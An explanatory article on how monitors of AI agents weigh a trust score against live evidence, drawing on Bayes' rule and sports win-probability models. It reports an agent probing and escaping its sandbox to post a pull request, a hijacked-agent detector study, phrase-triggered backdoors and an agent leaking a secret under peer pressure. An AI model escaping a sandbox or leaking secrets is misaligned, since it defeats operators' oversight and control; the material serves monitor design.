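# Weighing an AI agent's track record against its behaviour during a run

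## What a monitor knows before a run and what it learns during it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools to run commands, edit files, browse websites and send messages. A run is one task from start to finish. Runs can last hours with no person watching, so developers often add a monitor, a second program or model that follows the run and can flag, pause or stop it. Before the run, the monitor may have a trust score, a number that summarises how reliable the agent is, based on its past record, reputation or test results. During the run, the monitor collects live evidence, such as the agent's tool calls and outputs. Probability theory gives an exact rule for how much weight each should get, but applying it requires numbers that are often hard to obtain for AI agents.

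OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a run in which an agent's track record and its behaviour supported different conclusions. A new model, trained for long tasks, was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's own instructions, which ask for a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub. The model's sandbox, an environment without outside access, blocked this. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and opened a public pull request.

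Before the run, the record gave little cause for alarm, since OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured behaviour of this kind and earlier models had stopped when they hit a sandbox limit. During the run, the model spent an hour trying to get around a block. A monitor that relied only on the record would have let the run continue, but one that ignored records would also interrupt many harmless agents that retry a failed download. After incidents like this one, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it.

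### What a signal is worth

The calculation starts from a definite claim, for example "this run will break a limit that the operator set". The prior is the probability of that claim before any evidence from the present run counts, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds: the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999. In this form the rule is a multiplication:

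posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of signal 1 × likelihood ratio of signal 2 × …

A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if the agent is misbehaving than if it is not. A ratio of 1 carries no information, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against misbehaviour.

Suppose a monitor sees the agent retry a blocked network request (ratio 5), a second checker flag the run (ratio 2), and the agent start scanning the sandbox for open ports (ratio 20). These ratios are invented for illustration. Together they multiply the odds by 200, but the final odds also depend on the odds before the run.

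| | Agent with a long clean record | New agent with little testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2% (1 in 50) |
| After the retry | 0.5% | 9% |
| After the second checker | 1% | 17% |
| After the port scan | 17% | 80% |

The agents' odds differ by a factor of about 20 at both the top and the bottom of the table. The difference between their records changes the odds as much as one port scan does. The trust score is therefore one more factor in the product, and it should count exactly as much as a live signal of the same size.

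A tester can measure a detector's likelihood ratio by running it on cases with known outcomes and dividing the share of bad runs it flags by the share of good runs it flags. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) applies this method to AlignmentCheck, a released prompt that has a language model judge whether each action serves the user's goal. The recorded runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants text meant to hijack an agent. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of benign ones, a ratio of about 5. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of benign ones, a ratio of about 23.

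Much higher ratios exist. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for the classifier that allows or blocks single actions in Claude Code, a coding agent. The classifier blocked 83% of real "overeager" actions, such as deleting remote branches when the user had only said to clean up old ones, and 0.4% of ordinary actions, a ratio of roughly 200. This ratio is uncertain because it rests on only 52 overeager actions and the two rates come from separately collected datasets. The classifier lets through 17% of overeager actions and 99.6% of ordinary ones, so a pass divides the odds that an action is overeager by about 6.

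The ratio also depends on what the good runs look like. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple classifier that flagged 77% of attacked runs in a synthetic benchmark. It flagged 12% of ordinary benign runs, which gives a ratio of about 6.5. But it flagged 39% of the "hard negatives", harmless runs that resemble attacks, which gives a ratio of 2. If a team's legitimate work often looks suspicious, its monitor's ratio is likely to be closer to 2.

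### Rare misconduct and false alarms

For an agent with no record of its own, the natural prior is the base rate, the share of all comparable runs that go wrong. When the base rate is low, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. If 2% of runs are hijacked, a flag from AlignmentCheck is right 9.6% of the time with Llama and 32% of the time with Claude. The simple classifier does worse, with 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Yet its AUROC is 0.879, meaning that a random attacked run scores higher than a random harmless one 88% of the time. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so a high value does not rule out mostly false alarms.

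Test sets tend to hide the effect of a low base rate. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven detector evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 97% to 99% of flags were correct, but 87% of the runs were failures, a rate that, according to the paper, no real deployment matches. At that failure rate, 97% precision corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 5, so if 2% of runs failed, about one flag in eleven would be correct. Psychologists call ignoring the base rate the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict misconduct before it happens, scores monitors at a base rate of 8% to guard against it.

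Even 2% may be far too high for agents in ordinary use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate attack exercises, and none at the highest severity. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs. This rate leaves out whatever the monitor missed, and it can't be used as a base rate for milder misconduct. But with a prior of 1 in 10,000, signals that multiply the odds by 200 raise the probability only to 2%.

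### Counting one piece of evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each ratio accounts for the signals already in the product. Suppose the second checker in the worked example is the same model as the first with a reworded prompt, and it flags the run because of the same network retry. It would do so whether or not the agent was misbehaving, so once the monitor has counted the retry, the second flag has a ratio of 1 and the product is 100. The probability of misbehaviour is then 9% for the agent with the clean record and 67% for the new agent, compared with 17% and 80% in the naive calculation.

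It is easy to count the same evidence twice with real systems. Anthropic's classifier has two stages. A fast filter flags 93.4% of overeager actions and 8.5% of ordinary ones, a likelihood ratio of 11. The same model then uses more reasoning to check whatever the filter flagged. The two stages together have a ratio of about 200, which already includes the filter's 11. If both stages flag an action with a 1-in-1,000 prior probability of being overeager, the 200 alone raises that probability to 17%. Multiplying 11 by 200 would wrongly raise it to nearly 70%.

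Using several different models helps less than one might expect, because their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label the same 1,000 language-inference items and measured how often they erred together. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent votes. The nine models had an r of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would be right 99.99% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels and estimated, by the same formula, that they were equivalent to about 2.6 votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new prompt for the same family added little.

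Agents can also produce the repetition themselves. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coordinated group can pass one claim through many accounts until it looks like independent agreement. A monitor that counts each repetition as separate evidence will assign the claim very high confidence based on a single source.

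A trust score can overlap with live evidence in the same way. If a model that scores the run has already seen the agent's reputation, its score contains the prior, and multiplying by the prior again counts the record twice. One crude protection is to shrink the evidence. *Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) raises a language model's probabilities for hidden market conditions to a power between 0 and 1 before combining them with a prior. The model's output has no effect at a power of 0 and full effect at 1. Raising a likelihood ratio of 200 to the power of one half reduces it to about 14, and the agent with the 1-in-1,000 prior ends at 1.4%. Someone has to choose the power, though, and Dixon sets it by hand. Reweighting also cannot supply missing information. In Kohli's tests, established methods for combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judging.

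### A prior as a number of imaginary runs

A prior of 1 in 1,000 might be a guess, or it might summarise ten thousand recorded runs. The guess should give way to new evidence much faster. A convenient way to express the difference is to treat the prior as a number of imaginary past runs, n0, with a failure rate of m. After k failures in n real runs, the estimated failure rate is

(n0 × m + k) / (n0 + n)

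Statisticians derive this from the Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible failure rate is. Its two parameters act as running counts of failures and successes. The prior's share of the weight is n0 / (n0 + n), where n0 is the number of imaginary runs and n is the number of real ones, so it falls to one half when the two numbers are equal.

Suppose m is 1 in 1,000 and an agent then fails twice in 100 runs. If the prior is worth 10,000 runs, the estimate rises from 0.10% to 0.12%. If the prior is worth 100 runs, the estimate rises to 1.05%, about nine times as high as with the stronger prior.

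Choosing n0 is the difficult part, because it should reflect both how many old runs there were and how closely they resemble the new ones. A thousand ten-minute test runs on a previous version of a model might count as only a handful of imaginary runs when the next task lasts two days. In OpenAI's sandbox incident, for example, earlier models had given up at the obstacle, so their record was a poor guide to how a more persistent successor would behave.

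### A bad agent or a bad run

People often use a single trust score to judge both whether an agent has a hidden bad trait and whether a run will end badly, although the two probabilities can be very different. Suppose that 1 agent in 1,000 has a hidden backdoor, that an agent with the backdoor sabotages 1 run in 100, and that other agents never sabotage a run. Before the first run, the chance that an agent has the backdoor is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that it will sabotage the run is 1 in 100,000. If the monitor catches one act of sabotage, the agent certainly has the backdoor, but the chance that it will sabotage the next run is still only 1 in 100. If the monitor instead sees 100 clean runs, the chance that the agent has the backdoor falls only to about 1 in 2,700.

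The prior also fades differently for the trait and for the outcome of a run. For the trait, it stays in the product across all the agent's runs, and only evidence can outweigh it. For the outcome, the passing of time is enough. If an agent has a 2% chance of a bad run, spread evenly over ten risky steps, then about 0.2% remains after nine harmless steps, although the monitor has learned almost nothing about the agent's character. Win-probability models in sport also estimate an outcome, a team's chance of winning, from the current state of the game. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a system that does this for a bug-fixing agent. The system learns how the agent moves between stages such as collecting information and trying a fix, and keeps recomputing the chance that the run ends in a working repair.

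*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) shows how much a monitor's accuracy depends on what it has to predict, even within one run. In the experiment, a peer agent presses a target agent for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret that its operator told it to keep. In one run the target refused four times, then posted the secret when the peer recast the request as a routine handoff. For every model call, Raghav asked whether the run would ever leak, whether it would leak in this round or the next, and whether that call was the leak. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations just before the model writes, was very good at spotting the leaking call. On test runs of Qwen3-32B, it ranked that call above a harmless one from the same scenario and round 98% of the time. It was only modestly accurate about whether the run would leak in this round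 or the next, and weak on whether it would ever leak.

If that pattern holds outside six scripted scenarios, a decision about the next action should rest mainly on live evidence, and the trust score is more useful for judging a long run as a whole. A per-call detector is also poorly suited to stopping runs. Raghav's probe caught 82% of leaking calls at a threshold that flagged 5% of benign ones, but halting on any alarm would have stopped most benign runs. With 20 calls and independent errors, a 5% rate per call gives a 64% chance of at least one false flag. The chance is somewhat lower if errors cluster in the same runs.

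### When to stop the run

A probability does not settle what to do. Let F be the cost of a false stop, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability that the run will end badly. Stopping costs (1 − p) × F on average, and carrying on costs p × M. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

*The threshold model revisited* traces the idea in medicine to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* uses the formula in reverse, to infer from someone's threshold how they weigh the two errors. A man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

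If a miss is four times as bad as a false stop, the threshold is again 20%, and the agent at 17% can continue its run. If a miss is 49 times as bad, the threshold is 2% and the monitor should stop the run. Double counting can also change the decision. If a miss is seven times as bad, the threshold is 12.5%, so the monitor would let the agent continue at the correct estimate of 9% but stop it at the mistaken estimate of 17%.

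M should include only the harm that stopping would prevent. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) notes that an agent unlikely to finish its task may be just as unlikely to succeed after a restart, with less budget left, so a monitor can predict failure accurately and still make things worse by stopping the run. *RESCUE* (2026), on monitors for robots, expresses the trade-off as a break-even false alarm rate, which is the loss avoided by stopping real failures early divided by the extra loss from a false alarm, including the reset and the new attempt. The simple formula also compares stopping now only with never stopping, but a monitor that can check again after the next step has a reason to wait if that step is easy to undo.

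A monitor can block actions on weaker evidence when a mistaken block does little harm. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the refusal and usually finds another way, so a false alarm leads only to a retry. The system brings in a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If each false alarm ended the session instead, a 0.4% false alarm rate would end about a third of harmless sessions with 100 checked actions, assuming independent errors. A lower threshold also makes sense when a missed dangerous action would do more harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands in a study where human testers caught 13.6%, but it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

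The stakes should affect this threshold, not the trust score. Dixon distinguishes uncertainty, which is a property of a belief, from risk, which is a property of the losses from acting on it. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, likewise scores trust separately from an action's potential for damage, and allows the action only if trust divided by risk exceeds a threshold. *DynaTrust* (2026), a defence against sleeper agents (agents that behave well until something triggers them), combines the two. It bases trust on a count of good and bad evidence, but scales the updates by how critical the task is and multiplies bad evidence by a large penalty. With a penalty of 20, one bad run in 100 looks like a failure rate of 17%. The score then no longer matches any frequency, and if the stopping threshold is also lower for critical tasks, the stakes are counted twice. The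 penalty is large because one confirmed malicious act is close to proof of a sleeper agent. But a monitor can use that evidence to update the odds that the agent is a sleeper, with a large likelihood ratio, without distorting the failure rate.

Stakes should change the probability of misbehaviour only when they change its base rate. If agents misbehave more often when they can reach money or production systems, the prior for those tasks should be higher.

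## American football: how the pre-game betting line fades

People who build live win-probability models for sport have much the same problem as people who design monitors for AI agents. They start with a pre-game forecast and have to decide how much it should still count as the score changes. Unlike most operators of AI agents, they can check their answer against thousands of finished games. American football is a convenient first case because one of its models is a single formula that directly gives the weight of the pre-game forecast at any moment.

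The forecast is the betting line, or point spread, which is the number of points by which bookmakers expect the favourite to win. If the line is 7, a bet on the favourite pays only if the team wins by more than 7. Like a trust score, the line condenses what people knew beforehand, such as past results and injuries, into one number. Stern (1991), in *On the Probability of Winning a Football Game*, compared the line with the actual margin of victory in three seasons of the National Football League (NFL). The differences approximately followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of slightly under 14 points. The line was about right on average, but it missed by more than 14 points in almost a third of games.

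### A formula for the rest of the game

To follow a game in progress, a model also needs an assumption about how leads change. Polson and Stern (2014), in *The Implied Volatility of a Sports Game*, use one that Stern introduced in 1994. The favourite gains points at a steady average rate, and random swings come on top, each independent of the swings before it. If a share τ of the game remains, the favourite should gain another L × τ points on average, where L is the line. The variance of the random part is proportional to the time left, so its standard deviation is σ × √τ, where σ is the standard deviation for a whole game. A team with a lead of d points then wins with probability

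Φ((d + L × τ) / (σ × √τ))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A team that is behind has a negative d, and an underdog has a negative L.

A popular public version is Pro Football Reference's *The P-F-R Win Probability Model*. The website took the structure from a book by the analyst Wayne Winston, who had built on Stern's work, and set σ at 13.45, the average for 1978 to 2012. The book does not explain how to adjust the line during a game. Winston suggested by email that the website scale the line down in proportion to the time left, as Stern's assumption also implies.

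The table applies this Stern–Winston model to a 7-point favourite, without accounting for which team has the ball. The last column gives the chance that a team trailing an equal opponent by 7 points will win.

| Minutes left | Points of the line still to come | Favourite, score tied | Favourite, 7 behind | Equal team, 7 behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 7 | 70% | – | – |
| 30 | 3.5 | 64% | 36% | 23% |
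| 15 | 1.75 | 60% | 22% | 15% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 58% | 14% | 10% |

The line fades because it is a forecast of 60 minutes of scoring. By half-time, half of that scoring is already part of the lead. A 7-point favourite that leads by 3 or 4 at half-time is doing about as well as expected, and its expected winning margin is still about 7. Adding the whole line to the lead would give 10 or 11, which counts the favourite's first-half advantage twice.

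In the formula, one point of lead is worth 1/τ points of line, which is two points at half-time and six with ten minutes left. The favourite's advantage in a tied game fades more slowly than this suggests, because there is also less time for luck to overturn it. With a quarter of the game left, only 25% of the line remains, but the favourite's chance of winning is still 10 percentage points above even, half the 20 at kick-off.

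Late in a game, which team has the ball and where can matter more than the betting line. Pro Football Reference accounts for this by adding "expected points" to the lead. Expected points are the average net value of the next score, given who has the ball and where. In its example, a 3-point favourite that leads by 7 with ten minutes left wins 91.3% of the time. If the opponent has the ball 20 yards from the favourite's goal line, the figure drops to 72.3%. Leaving out the betting line would lower the 91.3% only to about 90%.

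The confidence of the forecast depends heavily on σ, which sets how much random scoring the formula allows for in the rest of the game. In the 2013 Super Bowl, the Baltimore Ravens were 4-point underdogs but led 21–6 at half-time. Polson and Stern had inferred a σ of 10.6 from the pre-game odds, which gives the Ravens a 96% chance of winning. The betting market's estimate was 90%, which corresponds to a σ of 14, close to the usual value for an NFL game. Both calculations use the same lead and the same faded line, so the difference comes entirely from σ. The Ravens won by 3, although the market's estimate of their chances had been only 30% late in the game.

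### When an agent's prior should fade

The prior for a run's outcome fades like the betting line, as risky steps pass without harm. But τ has to be the share of the risk that remains, which may depend little on the time left. Suppose an agent reads files for nine hours and then spends five minutes changing a production database. Almost all of the risk remains after the nine hours, so the trust score should keep almost all of its weight. Also, unlike a football game, a run often has no known length, so a monitor has to estimate how many steps are left.

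The prior for a hidden trait does not fade as time passes. A 7-point favourite in a tied game with ten minutes left is still the better team, but it has less time to use its advantage. In the Stern–Winston model, the line for a rematch would again be 7. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent has a backdoor that a certain phrase activates. If the phrase does not appear in the first thousand steps, a normal agent and a backdoored one would have behaved identically, so the probability is still 1%. A monitor that faded this prior over time would come to trust the agent without any evidence in its favour.

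The formula also keeps its estimate of the teams' strength fixed throughout the game. If a 7-point favourite is 21 points behind at half-time, the formula still predicts that the favourite will outscore its opponent by 3.5 points in the second half, even if the favourite's quarterback is injured. This would be a serious flaw in an agent monitor. When OpenAI's model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, its behaviour was also evidence of how it would treat the next restriction. The predicted risk for the rest of such a run should go up, however little of the run remains.

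### The line as an input to a learned model

The Stern–Winston model derives its rate of fading from an assumption, while other models estimate from past games how much the line matters at each stage. The free software package nflfastR has two win-probability models, one with the line and one without it. Both add up the results of many decision trees that each sort plays by thresholds such as "more than 900 seconds left".

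Baldwin (2020), in *nflfastR EP, WP, CP xYAC, and xPass models*, reports that adding the betting line cut the share of plays for which the model favoured the wrong team from 27% to 23%. Log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, fell from 0.52 to 0.44. Both versions of the model were well calibrated, meaning that teams given a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. The average gap between forecast and result was 0.55 percentage points without the line and 0.66 with it. A well-calibrated model can therefore still gain accuracy from a prior such as the line. Similarly, a monitor that ignored trust scores could be calibrated over all agents together while overrating the risk from the reliable ones and underrating the risk from the rest.

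The nflfastR code fades the betting line by multiplying it by exp(−4 × share of the game elapsed), which leaves 37% of the line after the first quarter, 13.5% at half-time and 5% after the third quarter. The linear rule leaves 75%, 50% and 25%. Baldwin fades the line because the unfaded version made calibration worse on seasons left out of the training data, most of all in the fourth quarter.

The formula multiplies the line by 0.135 at half-time, but training determines how much weight the line gets. Decision trees use only the order of the values, and multiplying every line by the same positive number does not change that order. Since the clock is a separate input, the trees can set different thresholds at different times and give the faded line a large or a small effect.

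*Using random forests to estimate win probability before each play* (Lock and Nettleton, 2014) measures how much a model relies on each input by scrambling that input and recording how much worse the forecasts become. The model is a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Lock and Nettleton trained it on the 2001 to 2011 seasons, with the unfaded line as an input, and tested it on 2012. The line mattered more than the score only in the first quarter. Scrambling the line raised the average squared error by 0.054 in the first quarter, 0.029 in the second, 0.014 in the third and 0.005 in the fourth. Scrambling the score raised it by 0.047, 0.098, 0.153 and 0.235.

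These figures are not exactly weights either, because they also depend on how much an input varies, and leads grow wider as a game goes on. But Lock and Nettleton did not program the forest to rely less on the line over time, so the decline comes from the data. They also included the lead divided by a power of the seconds left as an input. Of the six powers they tried, the square root worked best, and the Stern–Winston formula also divides the lead by the square root of the time left.

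The simple formula is about as accurate as the random forest. Ruscio and Brady (2021), in *Estimating Win Probability for NFL Games*, compared them on 669,924 plays from 4,240 games. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The formula scored 0.15185 and the forest 0.15188. The formula was slightly better early in the game, and the forest was better from soon after half-time.

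The formula does poorly late in the game because σ × √τ approaches zero as the clock runs down, which makes the forecasts extreme even though a single play can still be worth seven points. Ruscio and Brady stopped the model's clock at 450 seconds, and the score improved to 0.1509. With overtime included, their final version scored 0.1511 and the forest 0.1522. They chose 450 seconds by trying different values on the same games, so part of the gain may be luck. Their test also left out the separate model that Pro Football Reference has used since 2016 for the last five minutes. The problem would be worse for an agent, since one command can do all the damage in a run. A monitor can make the same mistake if its forecasts grow steadily more extreme as a run nears its end.

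Differences in the fifth decimal place mean nothing here, because all plays in a game share one result and the 669,924 plays therefore contain only 4,240 outcomes. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) describes play-by-play data as noisy and highly correlated, and uses simulated games to show how hard it is to fit an accurate model to such data. The same caution applies to agent data, where a thousand runs of 50 steps each contain only a thousand outcomes, even if a monitor scores every step.

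### Blown leads

Whether a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold raises an alarm depends on the highest value its forecast reaches. People easily misjudge how high a good forecast will go before it turns out wrong. In the 2023 Super Bowl, the Philadelphia Eagles led the Kansas City Chiefs 24–14 early in the second half. Their win probability peaked at 78.4% (Pipping and Wyner, 2025, *A Paradox of Blown Leads*), but they lost 38–35. Such a collapse should happen more often than the 21.6% of the time that this peak might suggest.

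Pipping and Wyner simulated 10,000 games between equal teams, with so many possessions that the win probability moved almost continuously. In half of the games, the losing team's win probability had reached at least 66% at some point. They then looked up the nflfastR forecasts for the 645 real NFL games since 2002 with a betting line under 2 points. In half of these games, the loser's win probability had reached at least 67%.

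A short argument about fair bets explains the pattern. Imagine a ticket that pays 1 if a team wins and 0 if it loses, and whose price always equals a calibrated win probability. Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, explains why no rule for when to sell such a ticket can produce a profit or a loss on average. A buyer pays the starting price p and plans to sell as soon as the price reaches α. If the price never gets there, the team has lost and the ticket is worth nothing, because a price that moves continuously cannot reach 1 without passing α. The buyer therefore ends up with α or with 0, and the average must equal p:

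α × (probability of reaching α) = p

So the forecast reaches α with probability p/α. From there the team loses with probability 1 − α, so it reaches α and then loses in a share (p/α) × (1 − α) of all games. The opponent starts at 1 − p and does the same in a share ((1 − p)/α) × (1 − α). Only one team can lose, so the two shares add up to

(1 − α)/α

This is the share of games in which the loser had a win probability of α or more at some point. It equals one half when α is 2/3, which matches the medians of 66% and 67%. For α = 78.4% it is 27.6%, within the range of 25% to 30% that Pipping and Wyner give for the Eagles' defeat. The formula also implies that the loser's peak averages 69.3%, compared with 69.0% in the simulation and 68.6% in the real games.

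The 21.6% figure is correct for a team at the moment it reaches 78.4%. But sometimes both teams reach that level in the same game. Between equal teams, an average of 1.28 teams per game do so, and 21.6% of 1.28 is 27.6%. The formula also holds for unequal teams, as long as α is at least the favourite's chance at kick-off.

Real forecasts jump, so they can overshoot α. If a touchdown takes a team from 60% to 85%, the ticket's owner sells at 85% instead of 78.4%. The average proceeds must still equal p, so the forecast must reach α less often than it would without jumps. For a calibrated forecast with jumps, p/α is therefore an upper limit on the probability of reaching α at any point in the game, no matter how often the forecast changes. This is a case of Ville's inequality.

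Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *The Blown Lead Paradox*, proved these results and used them to test ESPN's published forecasts from 2018 to 2024. Across 1,848 NFL games, the losers' peaks showed no overall departure from the theory. Across 8,276 National Basketball Association (NBA) games, there were more extreme peaks than the theory predicts. NBA teams whose forecast had just passed 95% for the first time went on to lose 6.5% of the time, while the forecasts implied 4.2%. In the NFL, such teams lost 4.6% of the time against an implied 3.3%, a gap that could be due to chance. But at 99%, the NFL forecasts were also too high, as teams lost 1.6% of the time against an implied 0.5%.

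Pipping-Gamón and Wyner had found little wrong with the NBA forecasts in a conventional calibration check. They compared forecasts with results at 20 fixed points in the game, and only 2 of 196 groups of forecasts were clearly off, both at the extremes. That check is less sensitive because it divides the games among many small groups. But first crossings are also a harder test, because they occur when the forecast has just risen and so include brief upward errors. The paper does not establish what caused the NBA result. A monitor with an alarm threshold acts at first crossings, so its designers should test calibration there as well as at fixed times.

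### How often a monitor's alarm can go off

The same limit applies to a monitor that keeps updating the probability that a run is bad. With a prior of 1% and an alarm threshold of 50%, a calibrated forecast triggers the alarm in at most 0.01/0.5 = 2% of runs, or 200 runs in 10,000. If the forecast moves smoothly, about half of the alarms are false. The table gives the limits for other thresholds with the same prior.

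| Alarm threshold | Runs that ever trip the alarm, at most | Good runs that trip it, at most | Share of alarms that are false, if the forecast moves smoothly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 9.1% | 90% |
| 20% | 5% | 4.0% | 80% |
| 50% | 2% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 10% |

The limits are exactly or nearly proportional to the prior. For an agent with a prior of 0.1%, at most 0.2% of runs can trip an alarm set at 50%. Jumps in the forecast make alarms rarer and more accurate. If the evidence always arrives in one piece that raises the forecast from 1% to 80%, only 1.25% of runs trip the alarm, and four out of five alarms are right.

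Raising a 1% prior to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99. The accumulated ratio reaches 99 at any point in at most 1 in 99 good runs, and it reaches any number N above 1 in at most 1 in N. Some agent monitors use this rule to set their alarm thresholds. With a calibrated running forecast, the limit is the same for 20 calls or 2,000, whereas detectors that judge each call separately stop more harmless runs as the number of calls grows.

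Ville's inequality does not guarantee that the monitor catches anything. In football the forecast always ends at 0 or 100%, because everyone sees the final score, so every winner's forecast passes 50% at some point. But a monitor may never detect that an agent leaked a secret, or may detect it only after the leak. Its forecast can stay at 3% throughout a bad run and still be calibrated, if 3% of the runs that look like that one are bad.

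The limit also assumes that the prior is right. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs are bad but its trust score implies 10%. The evidence then has to multiply the odds by only 9 to trip an alarm set at 50%, so up to 11% of good runs can trip it, and only about one alarm in twelve is correct. If the trust score is instead too favourable by a factor of ten, implying 0.1%, the evidence has to multiply the odds by 999, and the true probability is already 91% when the monitor's forecast reaches 50%.

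Operators can look for such errors by checking how flagged runs end, but stopping a run removes that evidence. A football game continues after the forecast passes 95%, whereas nobody learns how a stopped run would have ended unless people review it or the agent continues in a sandbox. Operators can still do a partial check using runs that stay below the alarm threshold, since those continue. With a 1% prior, at most 9.1% of good runs should ever reach a forecast of 10%. If the share is clearly higher, the monitor's forecast rises too easily. A lower share proves little, because jumps in the forecast also reduce it.

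## Basketball and soccer: fitting the weight of the pre-game forecast to past games

A model builder can search past games for the pre-game forecast weight that would have predicted them best, rather than derive the weight from an assumption as in the Stern–Winston formula. Maddox, Sides and Harvill (2022) did this for the NBA in *Bayesian estimation of in-game home team win probability for National Basketball Association games*. Their model keeps the pre-game forecast and the live estimate separate until the last step, so the weight of each is easy to see.

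The live estimate ignores which teams are playing. For each second and each lead, Maddox and colleagues counted how often the home team won in past games that came within three seconds and two points of that state. Some states are rare, so they added imaginary games, much as a monitor can treat its prior as a number of imaginary runs. Fourteen NBA experts estimated the chance of winning from various leads, and their estimate counted as more imaginary games when they agreed more closely. For example, a lead of 10 to 19 points late in the first quarter counts as 26 imaginary games, with the leading team winning 19.

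The pre-game forecast comes from the power ratings of the website TeamRankings.com. The final forecast is a weighted average of the two, where w is the weight of the live estimate:

forecast = (1 − w) × pre-game forecast + w × live estimate

In the simplest version, w is the share of the game already played. If a team had an 80% chance of winning before the game and the live estimate is 40%, the combined forecast is 70% after one quarter, 60% at half-time and 50% after three quarters.

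### Why a large lead should change the weight

Maddox and colleagues tried three rules for w and chose the coefficients of each to minimise the Brier score.

| What the weight depends on | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Time | 0.1622 |
| Time and lead | 0.1613 |
| Time, lead and squared lead | 0.1598 |

An example shows why the weighting rule should account for the size of the lead. Suppose a team with a 30% chance of winning before the game leads by 20 points at the end of the first quarter. The experts estimate that a team with such a lead has a 92% chance of winning. If the live estimate gets a weight of 25%, the combined forecast is 45%, so the team is still predicted to lose. If the 92% applies to equal teams, the Stern–Winston formula gives this team a chance of about 83%. A weighted average would have to give the live estimate a weight of about 85% to match that.

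The coefficients printed for the third NBA rule can't be right, because they would put all the weight on the pre-game forecast when a team leads by five points at the final buzzer. Maddox and colleagues' paper on college football (2022) has a usable rule based on time and lead. Its live weight is 0.096, plus 0.00018 for each second played, plus 0.025 for each point of lead, up to a maximum of 1.

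| | Score tied | 14-point lead | 21-point lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the first quarter | 26% | 61% | 79% |
| Half-time | 42% | 77% | 95% |
| After the third quarter | 58% | 94% | 100% |

Under this rule, a 14-point lead after one quarter takes slightly more weight off the pre-game forecast than three quarters of tied play. But when time runs out with a team ahead by 3 points, the rule still leaves 18% of the weight on the pre-game forecast, even though the game is over. A rule can be badly wrong about the last few seconds and still have a good average score, because those seconds are a very small part of the data.

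The ranking of the rules is less certain than it looks in the tables. For both sports, Maddox and colleagues fitted the weights to the same games they used for scoring, which favours rules with more coefficients. In college football, the time-and-lead rule scored 0.1250 and the rule with the squared lead did worse, at 0.1265. The second rule includes the first as a special case, so with the best coefficients it would score at least as well. The search for its coefficients must have stopped too early.

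### Averaging probabilities and multiplying odds

Averaging a pre-game forecast with an in-game estimate can lower a favourite's chance of winning even when it is well ahead, because an average always lies between the two numbers that go into it. KenPom's *In-game win probabilities* (2010), a post on a college basketball statistics site, gives the example of a 90% favourite that takes a 15-point lead in the first five minutes of a 40-minute game. Between equal teams, such a lead gives a 70.4% chance of winning, so averaging the two figures by time lowers the favourite's chance to about 87%.

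KenPom fixed this with a rule called log5, which amounts to multiplying odds. Equal teams start at odds of 1, so the leading team's odds of winning equal the lead's likelihood ratio, here 2.4. Multiplying by that ratio raises the favourite's odds from 9 to about 21, a 95.5% chance of winning.

Simple multiplication has its own problem, which is clearest when the same favourite is level at half-time.

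| 90% favourite | Average weighted by time | Odds multiplied | Stern–Winston formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 points ahead after 5 minutes | 87% | 95.5% | 96% |
| Level at half-time | 70% | 90% | 82% |

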